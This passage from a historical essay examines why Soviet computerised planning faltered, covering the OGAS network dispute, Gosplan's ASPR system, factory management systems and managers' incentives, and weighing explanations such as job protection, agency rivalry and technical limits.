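He is less convincing when he says that officials fully understood they would lose their posts because of the network, since he cites no letter or minute in which one of them says so. He also plays down the technical obstacles, arguing that Soviet engineers had overcome worse ones in building nuclear weapons and spacecraft. But those programmes needed only a small number of excellent machines, and the state gave them its best resources. A national network needed thousands of ordinary machines, reliable modems and decent telephone lines in provincial towns, which the Soviet economy was bad at supplying. Even with official backing,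 the 21 centres could not offer reliable remote access.

Peters (2016) reverses the usual Cold War picture in *How Not to Network a Nation*. He argues that the Americans built ARPANET with well-managed state subsidies and cooperation among researchers, while Soviet agencies fought one another like firms in an unregulated market. His account is not wholly independent of Gerovitch's, as he recalls that Gerovitch sent him a draft of *InterNyet* in 2008, when Peters was looking for traces of Glushkov in Moscow.

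The quarrel between TsSU and Gosplan fits his account well. But competition alone doesn't explain the network's failure, because the same state had successfully let the BESM and the Strela compete before choosing a winner. In 1966 it put TsSU in charge of the network, gave the ministries their own systems, and did not settle the disputes between them.

The comparison with ARPANET also makes the American achievement look larger than it was. ARPANET began in 1969 with four computers at research institutions, and its sponsors wanted to share computing power among scientists. Nobody expected it to plan industrial production. It failed even at sharing computing power, and grew because its users discovered electronic mail. No country has built what Glushkov proposed, so the Soviet failure to do so needs less explaining than the failure to build something like ARPANET. The useful contrast for the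 smaller network is how each country treated military technology. The American government encouraged companies and universities to take it over, whereas Soviet secrecy kept the army's networks from everyone else. Britain had no such secrecy, but it declined to pay for a similar network because it saw no commercial use for one.

Safronov (2022) offers the third explanation in *Bureaucratic and Technological Limitations of Computerization of Planning in the USSR*. He denies that the bureaucracy opposed computerised planning at all, and argues that the work stalled because machines and software were weak, planning was hard to turn into a program, and every agency wanted to interpret the idea to its own advantage and lead the project. He concludes that the trouble was too little command in the command economy. He also finds distrust among the "old" planners, but treats it as one obstacle among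 several.

Safronov's earlier paper, *The Gosplan Automated Planning System as a Necessary Step* (2019), describes how Gosplan won the contest. Gosplan first built its own computer system, ASPR, in which no other agency had a say. Once ASPR was running, Gosplan pressed the other agencies to connect their systems to it, with ASPR at the core of OGAS. Officials trying to stop computers from doing their work would probably not have done this.

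Whether the bureaucracy accepted the idea of a national network depends on how that idea is defined. Safronov says that through every revision the goal remained one nationwide system covering all the economic agencies. Kuteinikov, using many similar papers, concluded that the TsSU and Gosplan versions had lost the scientists' purpose, since they put computers into existing offices without automating management. Both can be right, because the agencies wanted computers, and even a network, provided that it left them in charge of their own figures.

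Safronov's explanation works best for the years from 1966, for which the files are fullest. It explains less about the decisions of 1965 and 1970, for which the top-level records are missing. It does not apply to the army's refusal in 1960, because the army did not want to take part in a civilian network, let alone lead one.

### The million jobs

The people with most to lose were accountants, statisticians, supply clerks and planners, about a million of them according to the design. None of the surviving evidence gives their views. Their superiors made the decisions and objected to the network on other grounds. The Defence Ministry said that military and civilian work did not mix. Starovsky, if Glushkov remembered correctly, said that his agency was already doing the job. Gosplan wanted planning to come before statistics, and Garbuzov apparently wanted to start with poultry farms.

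The prospect of a million redundancies may have frightened officials in all the agencies without anyone recording it. Kuteinikov thinks the proposal must have worried the bureaucracy, which is a reasonable guess because officials' importance depended partly on the size of their staffs. The network's advocates had predicted such resistance since Kitov's letter of January 1959, before any proposal had been refused, so they were bound to interpret later refusals that way. The agencies' actions are better documented than their fears. TsSU, Gosplan and the ministries all acquired computers, and each fought for a system it would control, which suggests agency rivalry more than job protection.

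## How Gosplan computerised its own work

While the agencies argued over a national network, Gosplan built its own computer system, called ASPR (the automated system of planning calculations). Gosplan's planners were both the system's customers and the people whose calculations it would take over. If educated officials block machines that do their work, these planners had the motive and the power to block ASPR.

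Most of the testimony comes from three insiders. Vladimir Kossov dealt with the programmers on behalf of the department that assembled the national plan, and decades later described this to Safronov. Kushnirsky, the model-builder who emigrated, reviewed some of the system's design documents. Grebnev, in his memoir *Советская экономика* ("The Soviet Economy"), recalls coming to Gosplan in 1970 straight from Moscow University's division of economic cybernetics. He took part in its computer modelling and left in 1986. None of the three spent his career on a single industry, as most of Gosplan's planners did, so the views of that largest group survive only second hand.

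### A centre built for the wrong machines

The government ordered a computing centre for Gosplan in October 1959, nine months after Kitov's letter to Khrushchev. In 1963 it became the Main Computing Centre. It ranked as a department of Gosplan, and several of its deputy heads came from the military centre that Kitov had run. Its first computers were Soviet, but from the later 1960s it used British machines made by Elliott, EMI and ICL, bought with foreign currency. The centre changed to Soviet machines of the ES series, modelled on the IBM 360, only in the 1980s.

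In 1970 the centre moved into a new twelve-storey building. The architects had designed it in the early 1960s for valve computers, with five double-height halls and powerful ventilation for the machines. By the time it opened, nobody made valve computers any more, and the newer models needed less space and more staff. Managers put people into half of the halls, where the staff complained of "dead air". The departments periodically swapped places so that everyone had a turn in a room with windows that opened.

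In 1971 Gosplan moved N. P. Lebedinsky, the head of the department that assembled the plan, to the computing centre and made him a deputy chairman of Gosplan. Putting someone so senior in charge of the computers suggests that Gosplan did not want them to fail, though it may still have wanted a showpiece. In 1972 Lebedinsky and the head of Gosplan, Nikolai Baibakov, hosted Fidel Castro at the centre. Kushnirsky thought that the leadership backed ASPR partly to show that it was willing to improve planning. It also expected some useful data banks, and the project caused the planners no trouble because they hardly took part in it.

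### From optimal plans to data processing

In the late 1960s Gosplan set up a subdepartment to organise ASPR, and it had a preliminary design by 1969. Сафронов describes the system as a cut-down version of the original network project, fitted to the planning problems Gosplan considered most important. The designers began by charting every step in preparing a plan. They found that staff first planned industrial output in physical units, and from that worked out the investment plan and then the plans for labour and costs.

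The full system had more than fifty subsystems on three levels. The top level dealt with the plan as a whole, the middle one with areas such as investment, labour, living standards and material balances, and the lowest with individual industries. Each republic's planning committee was to have its own version. TsSU, the ministries, the State Bank and the committees for prices, supply and construction were building separate systems, which Gosplan wanted to connect to ASPR as the core of OGAS.

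Kushnirsky recalls a debate over where Gosplan's data should come from. One group of designers wanted to rely on the ministries' data. Gosplan preferred to process figures directly from the factories, because it expected them to be more reliable. This would have let it check the ministries' claims, so the ministries had good reason to dislike the scheme. In Grebnev's account of the 1970s, however, the figures still arrived from the ministries on paper.

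At first the promoters promised that optimisation would replace most planning calculations. The head of the ASPR subdepartment later published a more modest estimate. He wrote that straightforward data processing made up 90 percent of the work on the annual plan, the one that factories had to obey, and that optimisation suited 35 percent of the calculations in five-year plans and 43 percent in longer ones. Kushnirsky did not trust the exact percentages but thought the admission important.

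Progress was slow even on these terms. The designers divided the work into stages, each with its own draft, technical and working documents, but nobody fixed the number of stages. Kushnirsky says the designers found it convenient to repeat the work for as long as there was money. Researchers at the institutes spent enormous amounts of time filling many volumes with descriptions of how Gosplan already planned. The documents Kushnirsky reviewed in 1976–1978 were so poor that he had difficulty working out their purpose.

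He was an outsider with a grievance. In 1973 he had proposed starting with one small subsystem for the main indicators of the plan and adding the rest later, and a leading designer had told him sharply that there was no need for "inventions". But Lebedinsky, the chief designer, also admitted serious faults in the first stage. Programmers had solved each problem separately, with incompatible methods and no common database, and staff still had to process some of the data by hand as it moved between computers. Gosplan's subsystems therefore could not yet exchange figures automatically when it was offering to run the core of a national network.

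Nakae (1988), in a Japanese research note on Soviet information systems, dates the second stage to 1978–1985. In 1980 the designers officially started the "central complex" of calculations, which resembled Kushnirsky's proposal and included output, investment, manpower and the most important balances. They then had to reformulate the problems they had already solved to fit the complex.

### The typing pool

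The largest claim about the Main Computing Centre is that from 1975 it calculated all state plans entirely on computers. Grebnev's account of the annual plan shows how this could be true of the plan documents but still give a misleading picture of how the planning was done.

The worst bottleneck in annual planning was copying. Around eighty ministries and republics sent in proposals and requests, and clerks copied the figures into tables for each product. When the planners had finished, the clerks rearranged the figures into a list for each ministry, which could contain hundreds of targets and allowances for thousands of resources. A modern spreadsheet would do this with one sorting command, but by hand it was slow and produced mistakes.

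Algol, the programming language the centre used, was awkward for such work. Moscow University graduates who worked there wrote their own language, "Document", which was simple enough for economists to use. The operators, who formed the centre's largest division, typed every incoming figure twice to catch errors. The computer sorted and printed the figures, and the printouts went to Gosplan's departments.

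Gosplan's planners went on working with pencils and abacuses, and the computer centre entered their changes from time to time, sometimes many times a year. The final draft of the plan went to the government as a computer printout, so officials considered planning highly automated. Grebnev writes that the computers did no calculating in this work and calls the arrangement a "Potemkin village". The centre's own staff said they were working as a typing pool.

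Kossov took a more favourable view. He considered "Document" the main benefit of ASPR because it brought order to the passing of figures between departments and showed who was late. Planners and programmers also used Party meetings, which were meant for discussing communism, to put pressure on people who missed deadlines.

His second benefit was that, with the detailed plan stored as 1,500 to 2,000 tables, the staff could send out the finished targets in three days instead of three weeks. This gain was limited because Gosplan was still correcting many targets in March, after it knew the size of the harvest and how much grain the country had to import.

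From the mid-1970s, computers probably stored, sorted and printed the state plans, but the people who decided on the numbers used other methods.

### Where a model did reach the plan

Grebnev calls Gosplan's computerisation a Potemkin village, except for one kind of work. From 1972 the centre used a model to correct the annual targets in the 1971–1975 five-year plan. The model was an input–output table of about 290 products and product groups, with the most important goods measured in physical units and the rest in roubles. The program searched for the balanced plan closest to the one the leadership had already approved, minimising the sum of the squared deviations from the old targets.

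Suppose there is a coal shortage of ten units. If one user loses all ten, the squared shortfalls total 100. If two users lose five each, the total is 50, and if ten users lose one each, it is only 10. The method therefore spreads a shortage thinly over many users. This is a sensible rule for officials who want to break as few promises as possible. But a planner may know that one user can easily do without coal and that another will have to stop its furnaces, and the formula leaves this out unless someone adds it.

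Kossov supplied that knowledge. He took a direct part in these calculations, and Grebnev thinks Kossov did the real optimising himself. He was pursuing a goal that only he knew and had probably never spelled out, with the program's solution as one of his constraints. Even here, the model's results did not go straight into the plan.

Models for whole five-year periods did worse, because the programmers had no approved plan to stay close to and had to invent a goal. Suppose each unit invested adds half a unit to output in every later year. By the end of the fifth year, a unit invested in the first year has returned two units, a unit invested in the third has returned one, and a unit invested in the fifth has returned nothing. If the goal is the greatest total consumption over the five years, the best plan invests as much as possible at the start and nothing at the end, which leaves the country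 without new factories in the sixth year.

Grebnev saw such results and called them the "humps of optimisation". Gosplan veterans told him they had seen the same effect decades earlier in calculations done by hand, so the computer was not at fault. The modellers dealt with it by setting minimums for consumption in the early years and for investment in the later ones. With enough minimums, the answer depended largely on the modellers' choices. One of them, Yakov Urinson, told users to ignore the absolute figures and look only at whether a change in the assumptions raised or lowered a result.

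Gosplan also used linear programming to choose sites for factories whose products were expensive to transport. The method suited the problem, but each republic wanted the factory for itself, and Kossov says the republics' design institutes all exaggerated the merits of their own projects.

### Why planners trusted their own figures

Until 1974 Liudmila Burova, a chief specialist with a doctorate in economics, made most of Gosplan's national income forecasts. She used an electric calculating machine for multiplication and division, and an abacus for the rest. She varied her assumptions about how much output each rouble of equipment would yield in industry, farming and construction, and drew on a feeling for numbers that her colleagues shared. Grebnev writes that each planner had a simple model of his part of the economy in his head. Many planners used abacuses until Gosplan closed.

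The section's head, Anatoly Dorovskikh, did not want a formal model in its place. He argued that a model takes its parameters from past statistics, while planners were supposed to create the future rather than forecast it. This argument is weak against models in general, because Burova's assumptions also came from experience, but it is stronger against trusting a model in a year when the government intends to change the structure of the economy.

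Some of the planners' other objections were about the data. French specialists who visited in the 1970s concluded that Gosplan's staff were in effect solving an input–output table by hand, but Grebnev says there was no such table. To estimate the demand for electricity, planners used norms for big consumers such as aluminium works and treated all other users as a single group. For copper or steel, they used norms for a different set of industries. Each set of norms was adequate for its own balance, but nobody could combine them into one square table for a computer to solve.

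In 1972–1973 Gosplan ordered the ministries to report how much of every other ministry's products they used per unit of output. According to Kushnirsky, their institutes calculated these coefficients by dividing the inputs each ministry was requesting by the output target it wanted. Multiplying such a coefficient by that target just gives back the ministry's request. If Gosplan changed the target, the institutes had to start again. Gosplan gave the project up as too expensive for the expected benefit.

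The planners also thought input–output tables lacked a check they valued. In a material balance, the figures for supply and use come from different people, whereas an input–output calculation derives one from the other. Kushnirsky writes that thousands of experienced planners checked one another at many points, which made it hard to show them what an optimising program would add.

He had seen a mathematical method fail. In the late 1960s his group drew a network chart of the Ukrainian plan, with more than 5,000 operations, to show which tasks had to finish before others could start. Work fell behind the chart, which soon lost its value. He still received a certificate confirming that the experiment had succeeded, and the Ukrainian planners never used the method again. A planner who had been through a few such campaigns could distrust the next one even if he did not fear for his job.

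Other knowledge, like that of the two weak bridges, never reached the programmers. Kossov gave a similar example from the textile industry. It was usually cheaper to put new machines into an old mill than to build a new one, but the columns in mills from the 1930s stood four metres apart and the new looms were six metres long. A programmer could have added the columns to the data if someone had told him about them, but he would also have needed to be told about every other obstacle of this kind.

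### Where the numbers came from

The plan for 1971–1975 shows how little of the process was calculation. The leadership issued its opening instructions in December 1967. Gosplan's industrial departments sent in proposals, and the summary department cut their requests for investment to make the totals balance. Through the spring and summer of 1968, the industrial departments answered that the growth the summary department wanted was impossible with so little money. Gosplan's board did not agree on the main figures until October, and the ministries did not receive the draft until April 1970. In July the Party adopted a new programme for agriculture, and Gosplan had to revise the draft again.

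By March 1971 the departments had prepared 235 balances, but several important ones did not balance, so Gosplan had the government demand that the ministries promise more output. Ministers whose proposals Gosplan had turned down raised them again that spring as delegates to the Party congress, and a special commission had to answer them within a day. Parliament passed the plan in November 1971, almost eleven months after it was supposed to start. If computers had saved two weeks of arithmetic in every round, they would have shortened these four years by a few months at most.

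Everyone involved expected the figures to be tactical. People at Gosplan joked that anyone who needed a camel with two humps should order one with three, since somebody would cut one off. The planners used tactics too. When a raw material was short and the country would have to import some, they assigned the whole shortage to the industry's most important factory, because the leadership was far more likely to release foreign currency for that factory than for a minor one. A program that shared out the material by importance would have removed the planners' best argument for the money.

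Grebnev argues that neither the computers of the time nor modern ones could have made Gosplan noticeably more effective, because the problem was people pursuing interests that often conflicted. This is a fair description of the bargaining, but it goes too far if it includes the copying, where he himself describes a large saving.

### Staff and duties

Year-by-year staff figures for Gosplan are missing, so it is impossible to measure how many posts ASPR saved or created. Grebnev gives rough totals of three to four thousand people in Gosplan's main buildings and about a thousand more at the computing centre. Nearly half were typists, copyists and other support staff. That suggests about two thousand planners, and roughly one computing centre employee for every two planners.

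The computers therefore came with a large new workforce. The departments for individual industries also grew, because every new kind of production brought its own norms to track. By the 1970s Gosplan had added a second building as large as the first, and it had no site for a third. The planners of defence industries occupied one floor in 1970 and more than two by the mid-1980s. Grebnev thought the shortage of space was by then limiting the planning system. An office this short of space would have welcomed a machine that reduced its need for staff.

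Computers reduced the work of sorting, copying and dispatch, which was done mostly by clerks and typists. There is no evidence that any of them lost a job or objected. For planners, the main change was that colleagues could now see who was delaying a table. Planners still decided targets and negotiated with ministries.

### Lack of command or fear for jobs

*Bureaucratic and Technological Limitations of Computerization of Planning in the USSR* concludes that the command economy had too little command, which is convincing for relations between agencies. Baibakov could not always get his way even in small matters. He wanted a furnace that would remelt titanium shavings to reduce the need for new titanium, but he could not get it into the work plan of the institute that designed such equipment. He was no more likely to make TsSU and the ministries rebuild their computer systems to suit Gosplan's.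 According to Safronov, this is why Gosplan first built ASPR on its own.

The explanation is weaker inside Gosplan, where a deputy chairman ran the project and had the money, the building and the machines. Even so, ASPR did mostly data processing there. Better command might have given it a common database sooner, but it would not have given the programmers the four-metre columns or honest requests from the ministries. *Technical limits* and *incentives* explain more of what happened at Gosplan.

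*The Failure of Automated System of Planning Calculations* (2022) blames Gosplan's theory instead, arguing that contradictions in the original concept misdirected the project from the start. Kushnirsky partly agrees, saying that the institutes had to copy existing planning practice or Gosplan would not pay them. But a better theory would still have needed figures from the same ministries.

The job-protection explanation has some support. Besides the distrust Safronov found among the "old" planners, Grebnev says each department guarded its information and traded it with the others. Such information loses its value once it is in a shared database. But the older specialists did pass on what they knew to the juniors assigned to them.

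However, Gosplan asked for its computers, spent foreign currency on them and used them for the tedious work. Its planners resisted letting a program set the targets, saying that the models rested on past data and that the figures were unreliable. The modellers confirmed much of this. No surviving letter or recollection records a planner saying that he would lose his post because of ASPR. Fear does not easily explain the indifference of Kossov, who had come from the mathematical economists and worked with the programmers for years. He enjoyed solving particular problems of automation but never thought the system as a whole was important.

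The test is weaker than it first appears, because ASPR never came close to replacing a chief specialist. Planners may have tolerated it for that reason, and nobody knows how they would have treated a system that could do their work.

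## Computerised management in Soviet factories

The figures in Gosplan's computers came from factories, where staff recorded them and managers approved them. From the mid-1960s the government also paid for computers in the factories. Soviet engineers called the system in a single factory an ASUP, or automated enterprise management system. They expected it to keep the accounts, track inventory and schedule production, and eventually to work out the factory's best plan.

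The fullest Western account is the CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987). An outside contractor wrote it from sources available by 26 May 1987, mostly Soviet journals, newspapers and textbooks. Soviet specialists were complaining fairly openly in print by then, so the contractor could show that the systems had disappointed people, but had much less evidence about why managers behaved as they did.

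### One signal from the workshop

The Moskvich car works in Moscow began designing its computerised management system in 1967. Kondratyeva (2025), in *ЭВМ и управление* ("Computers and Management"), describes it using the reports of the factory's computing centre, which survive only for 1972–1977. The factory made about 10,000 kinds of part, and because many passed through several workshops, its planners had to schedule up to 65,000 items. Each administrative office had its own representative in the workshop and its own stream of reports. About 80 percent of the information in these reports duplicated or contradicted information in others.

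The designers wanted a single signal to replace all this. When a worker finished a batch of parts, the computer would calculate his pay for the bookkeepers, the metal he had used for the supply department, and the new stock of half-finished parts for the production department. This followed Glushkov's rule that each figure should enter the system only once. But the first stage, which the factory introduced in 1971, ran its calculations only once a quarter, so nobody could use it to deal with a current shortage.

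Most other factories also used their systems for routine work. According to the CIA, accounting made up 40 to 50 percent of the calculations in the 1970s and planning about 40 percent. Planning mostly meant turning the ministry's annual figures into detailed targets. Optimisation was rare. Of 22 models that specialists wrote for the construction industry, only two had found any practical use a decade later.

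Planning and accounting in Soviet factories involved a lot of tedious work that computers could reduce. The annual plan of the Vladimir Ilyich electromechanical factory in Moscow contained four million figures in more than 8,000 documents. Planners at a large factory could spend six months on such a plan, and another three or four recalculating it if the ministry changed the targets. A computer could also replace rooms full of clerks who used abacuses, though some factories found that partly automating their accounting increased the labour it took.

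Even a good system depended on suppliers who ignored it. Glushkov helped to create one of the country's model systems at the television factory in Lvov. The system monitored production to the minute, but the factory could plan its supplies only to within three or four months, and the amount of working time lost hardly changed. Factories also had to request metal 125 days before the year began, when most of them would not know their orders for another three months, so the computer calculated how much metal they needed by multiplying guessed orders by a norm.

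### How many systems, and at what price

Official Soviet statistics divide the systems by type. The spending figures in the last column, which the CIA's contractor took from Soviet publications, cover all types, including 339 systems that served whole ministries.

| Years | Enterprise management | Territorial bodies | Data processing | Control of industrial processes | Spending, billion roubles |
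|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1970 | 151 | 61 | 13 | 170 | 1 |
| 1971–1975 | 838 | 631 | 108 | 564 | 3–5 |
| 1976–1980 | 389 | 454 | 133 | 1,306 | 6 |
| 1981–1985 | 296 | 339 | 259 | 2,611 | 11 (planned) |
| Total | 1,674 | 1,485 | 513 | 4,651 | 21–23 |

The CIA's best-known figure is that 8.4 percent of the country's 44,000 industrial enterprises had an ASUP. It comes from dividing 3,672 systems by 44,000, but the 3,672 include territorial and data-processing systems. Counting only the 1,674 enterprise systems gives about 4 percent, or less if some of them were outside industry or did not work. The contractor suspected that the statistics included some systems that barely functioned.

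The number of new ASUPs also fell by almost two thirds between the first half of the 1970s and the first half of the 1980s, although the contractor, using the combined count, thought that factories had gone on installing them at much the same rate. Over the same period factories installed more and more computers to control furnaces, chemical plants and other processes, so they were able to adopt some kinds of computer. Process controllers may have been more welcome because they helped a factory to meet its output target and reported on only one part of the factory. But computers suitable for process control were also scarce in the early 1970s and became easier to get later.

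Large factories had most of the computerised management systems. Almost all other organisations used adding machines, punched-card tabulators or small bookkeeping machines, which the contractor called "glorified calculators". TsSU, the statistical agency, provided computing services for about 91,000 organisations, but in 1982 it processed only 13 percent of their information on computers.

Official sources claimed substantial savings from computerised management, but the contractor found no firm evidence for such gains in general. Most of the figures came from formal calculations of "economic effectiveness" that institutes and factories could easily distort. A group of experts, starting from a survey of 103 enterprises, concluded in 1983 that a production-scheduling system could cut waste by 7.35 percent and a workshop's costs by 7 percent. Nikolai Fedorenko, the head of TsEMI, claimed that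 optimisation reduced unit costs by 5 to 7 percent, and a radio factory in Barnaul reported raising output by 7 percent. The CIA report contains no overall estimate.

A. M. Kizhner, who worked for a Siberian association that automated non-ferrous metal plants, found that most factories used their computerised management systems only to save labour in accounting. He calculated that the computers cost so much that a system would lose money even if it eliminated every administrative job, and could pay for itself only by increasing production or improving sales. JPRS, the American government's translation service, published a summary of his 1986 article in its *USSR Report* (1987).

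The totals in the table suggest that he was right. Planned spending for 1981–1985 comes to about three million roubles per new system, enough to pay some 1,300 people for a year at average wages. This overstates the price of a new system, since some of the money went to improve old ones, but few factories had administrative staffs close to that size.

### Why a factory hid what it could do

Ministries mostly planned "from the achieved level", adding a few percent to the previous year's output. Suppose a factory can make 120 units, its target is 100, and the ministry adds 3 percent each year to whatever it made. If the manager follows an optimising program and makes 118, he earns this year's bonus, but next year's target is 121.5, which he cannot reach. If he makes 101, the next target is 104, and he can keep meeting his targets for five years without new machines, so he has good reason not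 to follow the program.

Accurate records could hurt a factory director even if the computer system did no optimisation. When supplies failed, managers had to go on paying workers who had nothing to do, and near the end of a bad month they sometimes counted part of the next month's output towards the current month's total. If the wages, stores and production figures were in one database, an auditor could compare them. A contractor said that a system with automatic sensors and easy analysis would leave a director "naked before his critics".

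Factories kept separate computer files for each department, which hid discrepancies between them. Most printouts were plain lists that repeated the old handwritten reports and contained few comparisons. Managers showed little interest in devices that would record output directly from the machines. This pattern would fit people with something to hide, but an honest factory might have ended up with much the same arrangement, because designers delivered the systems in separate pieces and the computers had very small disks.

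Ministries gave factories little reason to report their needs honestly. The Barnaul factory sent its ministry accurate computer calculations of the materials it needed, but officials went on cutting its requests as they always had. A manager who expected a cut would do better to ask for too much. The officials' suspicion was also reasonable, because if the ministry had started to trust computer printouts, every factory would have had a reason to inflate the figures it entered.

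The fishing ministry solved part of the problem. It had a program for planning voyages, and it let trawler captains choose plans that were 3 to 4 percent better than those made by the old methods, though 7 to 8 percent worse than the program's best. A participant in a Soviet discussion of the scheme explained that captains could move closer to the optimum once the rules gave them and their superiors an incentive to do so. Only one ministry reported this, but it supports the incentives explanation, because captains used the program when its plans did not require their ships' full capacity. Elsewhere, most of the models that succeeded helped directors stay close to their existing plans.

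### A bonus for waste

The clearest example of such a clash predates factory computers. In the years after the war, Kantorovich and the mathematician V. A. Zalgaller worked out how to cut materials with as little waste as possible, and Zalgaller tried to introduce the method at a Leningrad wagon plant. Vershik recalls that such proposals conflicted with the bonus for people who collected more waste for recycling.

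Suppose workers get 80 kilograms of parts and 20 of scrap from each 100-kilogram sheet of steel, and a better cutting plan gives 90 and 10. The country gains ten kilograms of parts per sheet, but whoever earns the scrap bonus loses half of it. Although the bonus made sense on its own, because steelworks can melt down scrap, nobody had considered how it would affect attempts to reduce scrap.

Vershik tells this as a comic story and does not name the factory. In such a case, a worker could lose money under the new method even if he did not fear for his job and had no view on Marxism. Changing the bonus would have removed his objection.

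Resistance to a better plan was not always selfish. In the 1980s an institute worked out how to make pipes with less metal, but only the institute gained from the scheme. The factories' results got worse under it, Gosplan would not accept it, and customers did not want it because it did not provide the range of pipes they needed.

### Why the systems did not fit together

Gerovitch notes that the ministries' computer systems mostly could not exchange data. The ministries had little to gain from changing this, because each answered only for its own branch's plan. If a ministry's staff had spent a year adopting another ministry's product codes, most of the benefit would have gone to the other ministry or to Gosplan.

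Incompatible equipment and programs made matters worse, even where no ministry was guarding its secrets. Factories could seldom buy finished programs, so their own staff wrote them, and Kondratyeva notes that systems often differed between enterprises in the same industry. TsSU had equipped its district centres with the M-5000, a small computer whose programs did not run on the newer SM series. In the early 1980s engineers solved this with the SM-1600, which had two processors, one for each set of programs.

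V. I. Danilov-Danilyan, who ran a laboratory at the Academy of the National Economy, doubted that all the separate systems should be connected. In an article that JPRS translated, he quoted a colleague's complaint that joining them had become complicated and expensive. He replied that a factory's management was separate because the factory itself was separate, and that engineers should link computers only where this saved money or improved the service.

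He also gave another explanation for the failures. In the 1960s and 1970s scientists had often given organisations their systems as "something of a gift", without finding out what the staff wanted. The staff had not asked for the systems and would have had to work hard to use them, so they turned them down. On this view, many managers had no secret to protect and saw no use for the systems.

### Computers that arrived without programs

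On 30 December 1967 the government issued a decree intended to end the shortage of computers. *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2026) traces the results through recently declassified Party files. The decree called for 24,300 computers and 40 new factories by 1975, and for the modernisation of 56 existing factories. But the government soon cut the funding to a little over a third of the planned amount. In February 1971 a Party secretary in the Ukrainian town of Izmail asked what had happened to the calculator factory that the decree had promised. A Central Committee official replied that his factory and five others would not go ahead because nobody had provided the funds.

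Managers in the computer industry met their targets much as other managers did. In 1971 the industry exceeded its plan by 14 percent in roubles, but it built only 17 of the powerful BESM-6 machines and 450 of the medium-sized Minsk-32. The surplus came mostly from parts that factories supplied to one another within the same ministry, and from small machines for engineers' calculations. The industry also made too few printers and other attachments, which many customers needed more than another processor.

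Officials had considered three ways to catch up with the West. They could put all their resources into Soviet designs, buy foreign machines and copy them, or buy licences with the documents, equipment and programs. The radio ministry, which built the larger computers, preferred licences as the cheapest and quickest. The result was the ES series, or "Unified System", which the Soviet Union and five other socialist countries modelled on IBM's System/360. Its models ranged from small to large, and a program written for one was supposed to run on the others. The similarity to IBM machines also let the designers use Western software. About 10,000 people worked on the project, 6,000 of them in the Soviet Union.

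Many historians blame the decree for the end of independent Soviet computer design. Bodrova and colleagues found that it did not order this and planned a large increase in domestic production, but the ES machines still replaced the older Soviet models. Bodrova and colleagues attribute the slow start to the spending cuts, bad planning and a lack of specialists and software. There is good evidence for the lack of specialists and software. In 1972 organisations under the instrument-making ministry received six of the new computers without programs and could not put any of them into operation. Another stood idle at the Space Research Institute. The new model cost 50% more than the Minsk-32 and was slower.

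Service was still poor in the 1980s. The most widely used mainframes broke down about once a week. The radio ministry serviced less than 40 percent of the computers it had made, and the instrument-making ministry less than 12 percent. Organisations that had computers used them at less than half of capacity, while others could not get any. According to a Soviet institute director cited in Wellman's *A Chip in the Curtain* (1989), domestic microprocessors cost ten times as much as those elsewhere. Wellman also reports that more than 38 million computers of all kinds were in use in the United States at the end of 1987. Soviet factories built about 51,000 personal computers that year.

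The CIA's contractor thought managers' incentives mattered more than these shortages, partly because users had recently stopped naming equipment as their main complaint. Yet the same report quotes the mathematician Nikita Moiseyev, who complained in 1986 that industry was supplying too few computers and too few kinds of them. The two causes are hard to separate, because an unreliable machine is more dangerous to a manager who loses his bonus when he misses a target. A Soviet director might have to explain to his ministry a poor month caused by a bad system, which an American firm could absorb.

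### Four billion documents, or 800 billion

Gerovitch writes that the number of documents circulating in the Soviet economy each year rose from about 4 billion in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, after a huge effort to computerise the bureaucracy. He cites no source for either figure, so it is unclear who did the counting or what counted as a document.

The two figures probably measure different things. The first comes to about 16 documents a year for each inhabitant, and the second to almost 3,000. With some 130 million people at work, the second figure would mean about 25 new documents every working day for each worker, including manual workers.

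Computers could not have produced the increase. If the 3,672 systems in the CIA's count had printed all the extra documents, each would have had to print seven a second, day and night, for a year. A change of unit could explain the increase more easily. Each document in the Vladimir Ilyich factory's plan had about 50 lines and 500 separate figures, and Soviet computing centres measured their work in "document-lines". If one official counted documents and a later one counted lines or entries, the total would have risen sharply even if the paperwork had stayed the same. This is a guess, but the 200-fold rise should not be used as evidence about computers until somebody finds the original counts. The evidence is better for a more modest claim, that many factories added computer printouts to the paperwork they already had.

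### Clerks and directors

Bookkeepers and clerks did most of the work that the ASUPs took over. There is no record that they opposed the systems. Few had much reason to, since factories had their own motives for keeping surplus staff. By 1986 machines of some kind calculated wages at 73 percent of enterprises, apparently without conflict over jobs.

The directors' jobs were not at risk either, but they could lose control over what their ministries knew. They generally accepted computers for accounting but avoided uses that would have revealed the factory's capacity. In public, users complained about breakdowns, poor service and plans that changed too often, and these complaints were largely true.

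The evidence that directors were also hiding something is indirect. It comes from Soviet economists and the CIA's contractor, who worked out what the bonus rules would lead a sensible manager to do. Wellman describes a plastics manager who hides 12 percent of his raw materials and dreads a computerised audit, but admits that the man is fictional. No known letter or minute records a real director giving such a reason. Still, the fishing captains and the collectors of scrap behaved as the incentives explanation predicts. The job-protection explanation has very little support, because the resistance came from people whom computers could not replace rather than from those whose tasks the computers performed.

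## Why factories kept surplus workers, and the Shchekino experiment

In the spring of 1967, personnel officers from a large fertiliser works at Shchekino, a town in the Tula region south of Moscow, asked their ministry for 400 more workers just to keep the plant running. Less than a year later, the works had stopped asking and had begun to release staff. *The Shchekino Experiment* (Arnot 1985), a thesis, reconstructs this change mostly from Soviet newspapers and journals. The plant had largely the same people and machines, but the ministry had stopped taking back the wages of workers the plant managed without.

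Soviet leaders wanted labour-saving machines partly because the country was running out of workers. By 1970, 92 percent of the people able to work already had jobs in the state and collective economy. Yet most factories employed more people than they needed. A foreign firm ran one plant with 1,100 workers, but Soviet planners who bought the same plant assigned 1,860 to it, or 2,450 with auxiliary staff. Soviet economists put the surplus in industry at 10 to 15 percent.

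### Workers who cost the factory nothing

Ministries usually set a factory's wage fund, the sum it could spend on wages, by its approved number of staff. A factory with ten surplus workers received the money to pay them and lost it if it let them go. Surplus workers therefore cost a manager nothing, and he had uses for them. Supplies often came late, so a workshop could stand half idle for three weeks and then need the extra workers to make most of the month's output in the last one. Local Party officials also sent factory workers to the farms at harvest time, usually without lowering the factory's target.

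Workers used the slack too. Grebnev, the Gosplan economist, once spent a day of unpaid "voluntary" labour at a bearing factory, in a workshop that corrected small defects by hand. The workshop reported processing the same quantity all year, but its workers hid finished bearings in storerooms during the colder months and handed them over in summer, when most of the workers were away on their garden plots.

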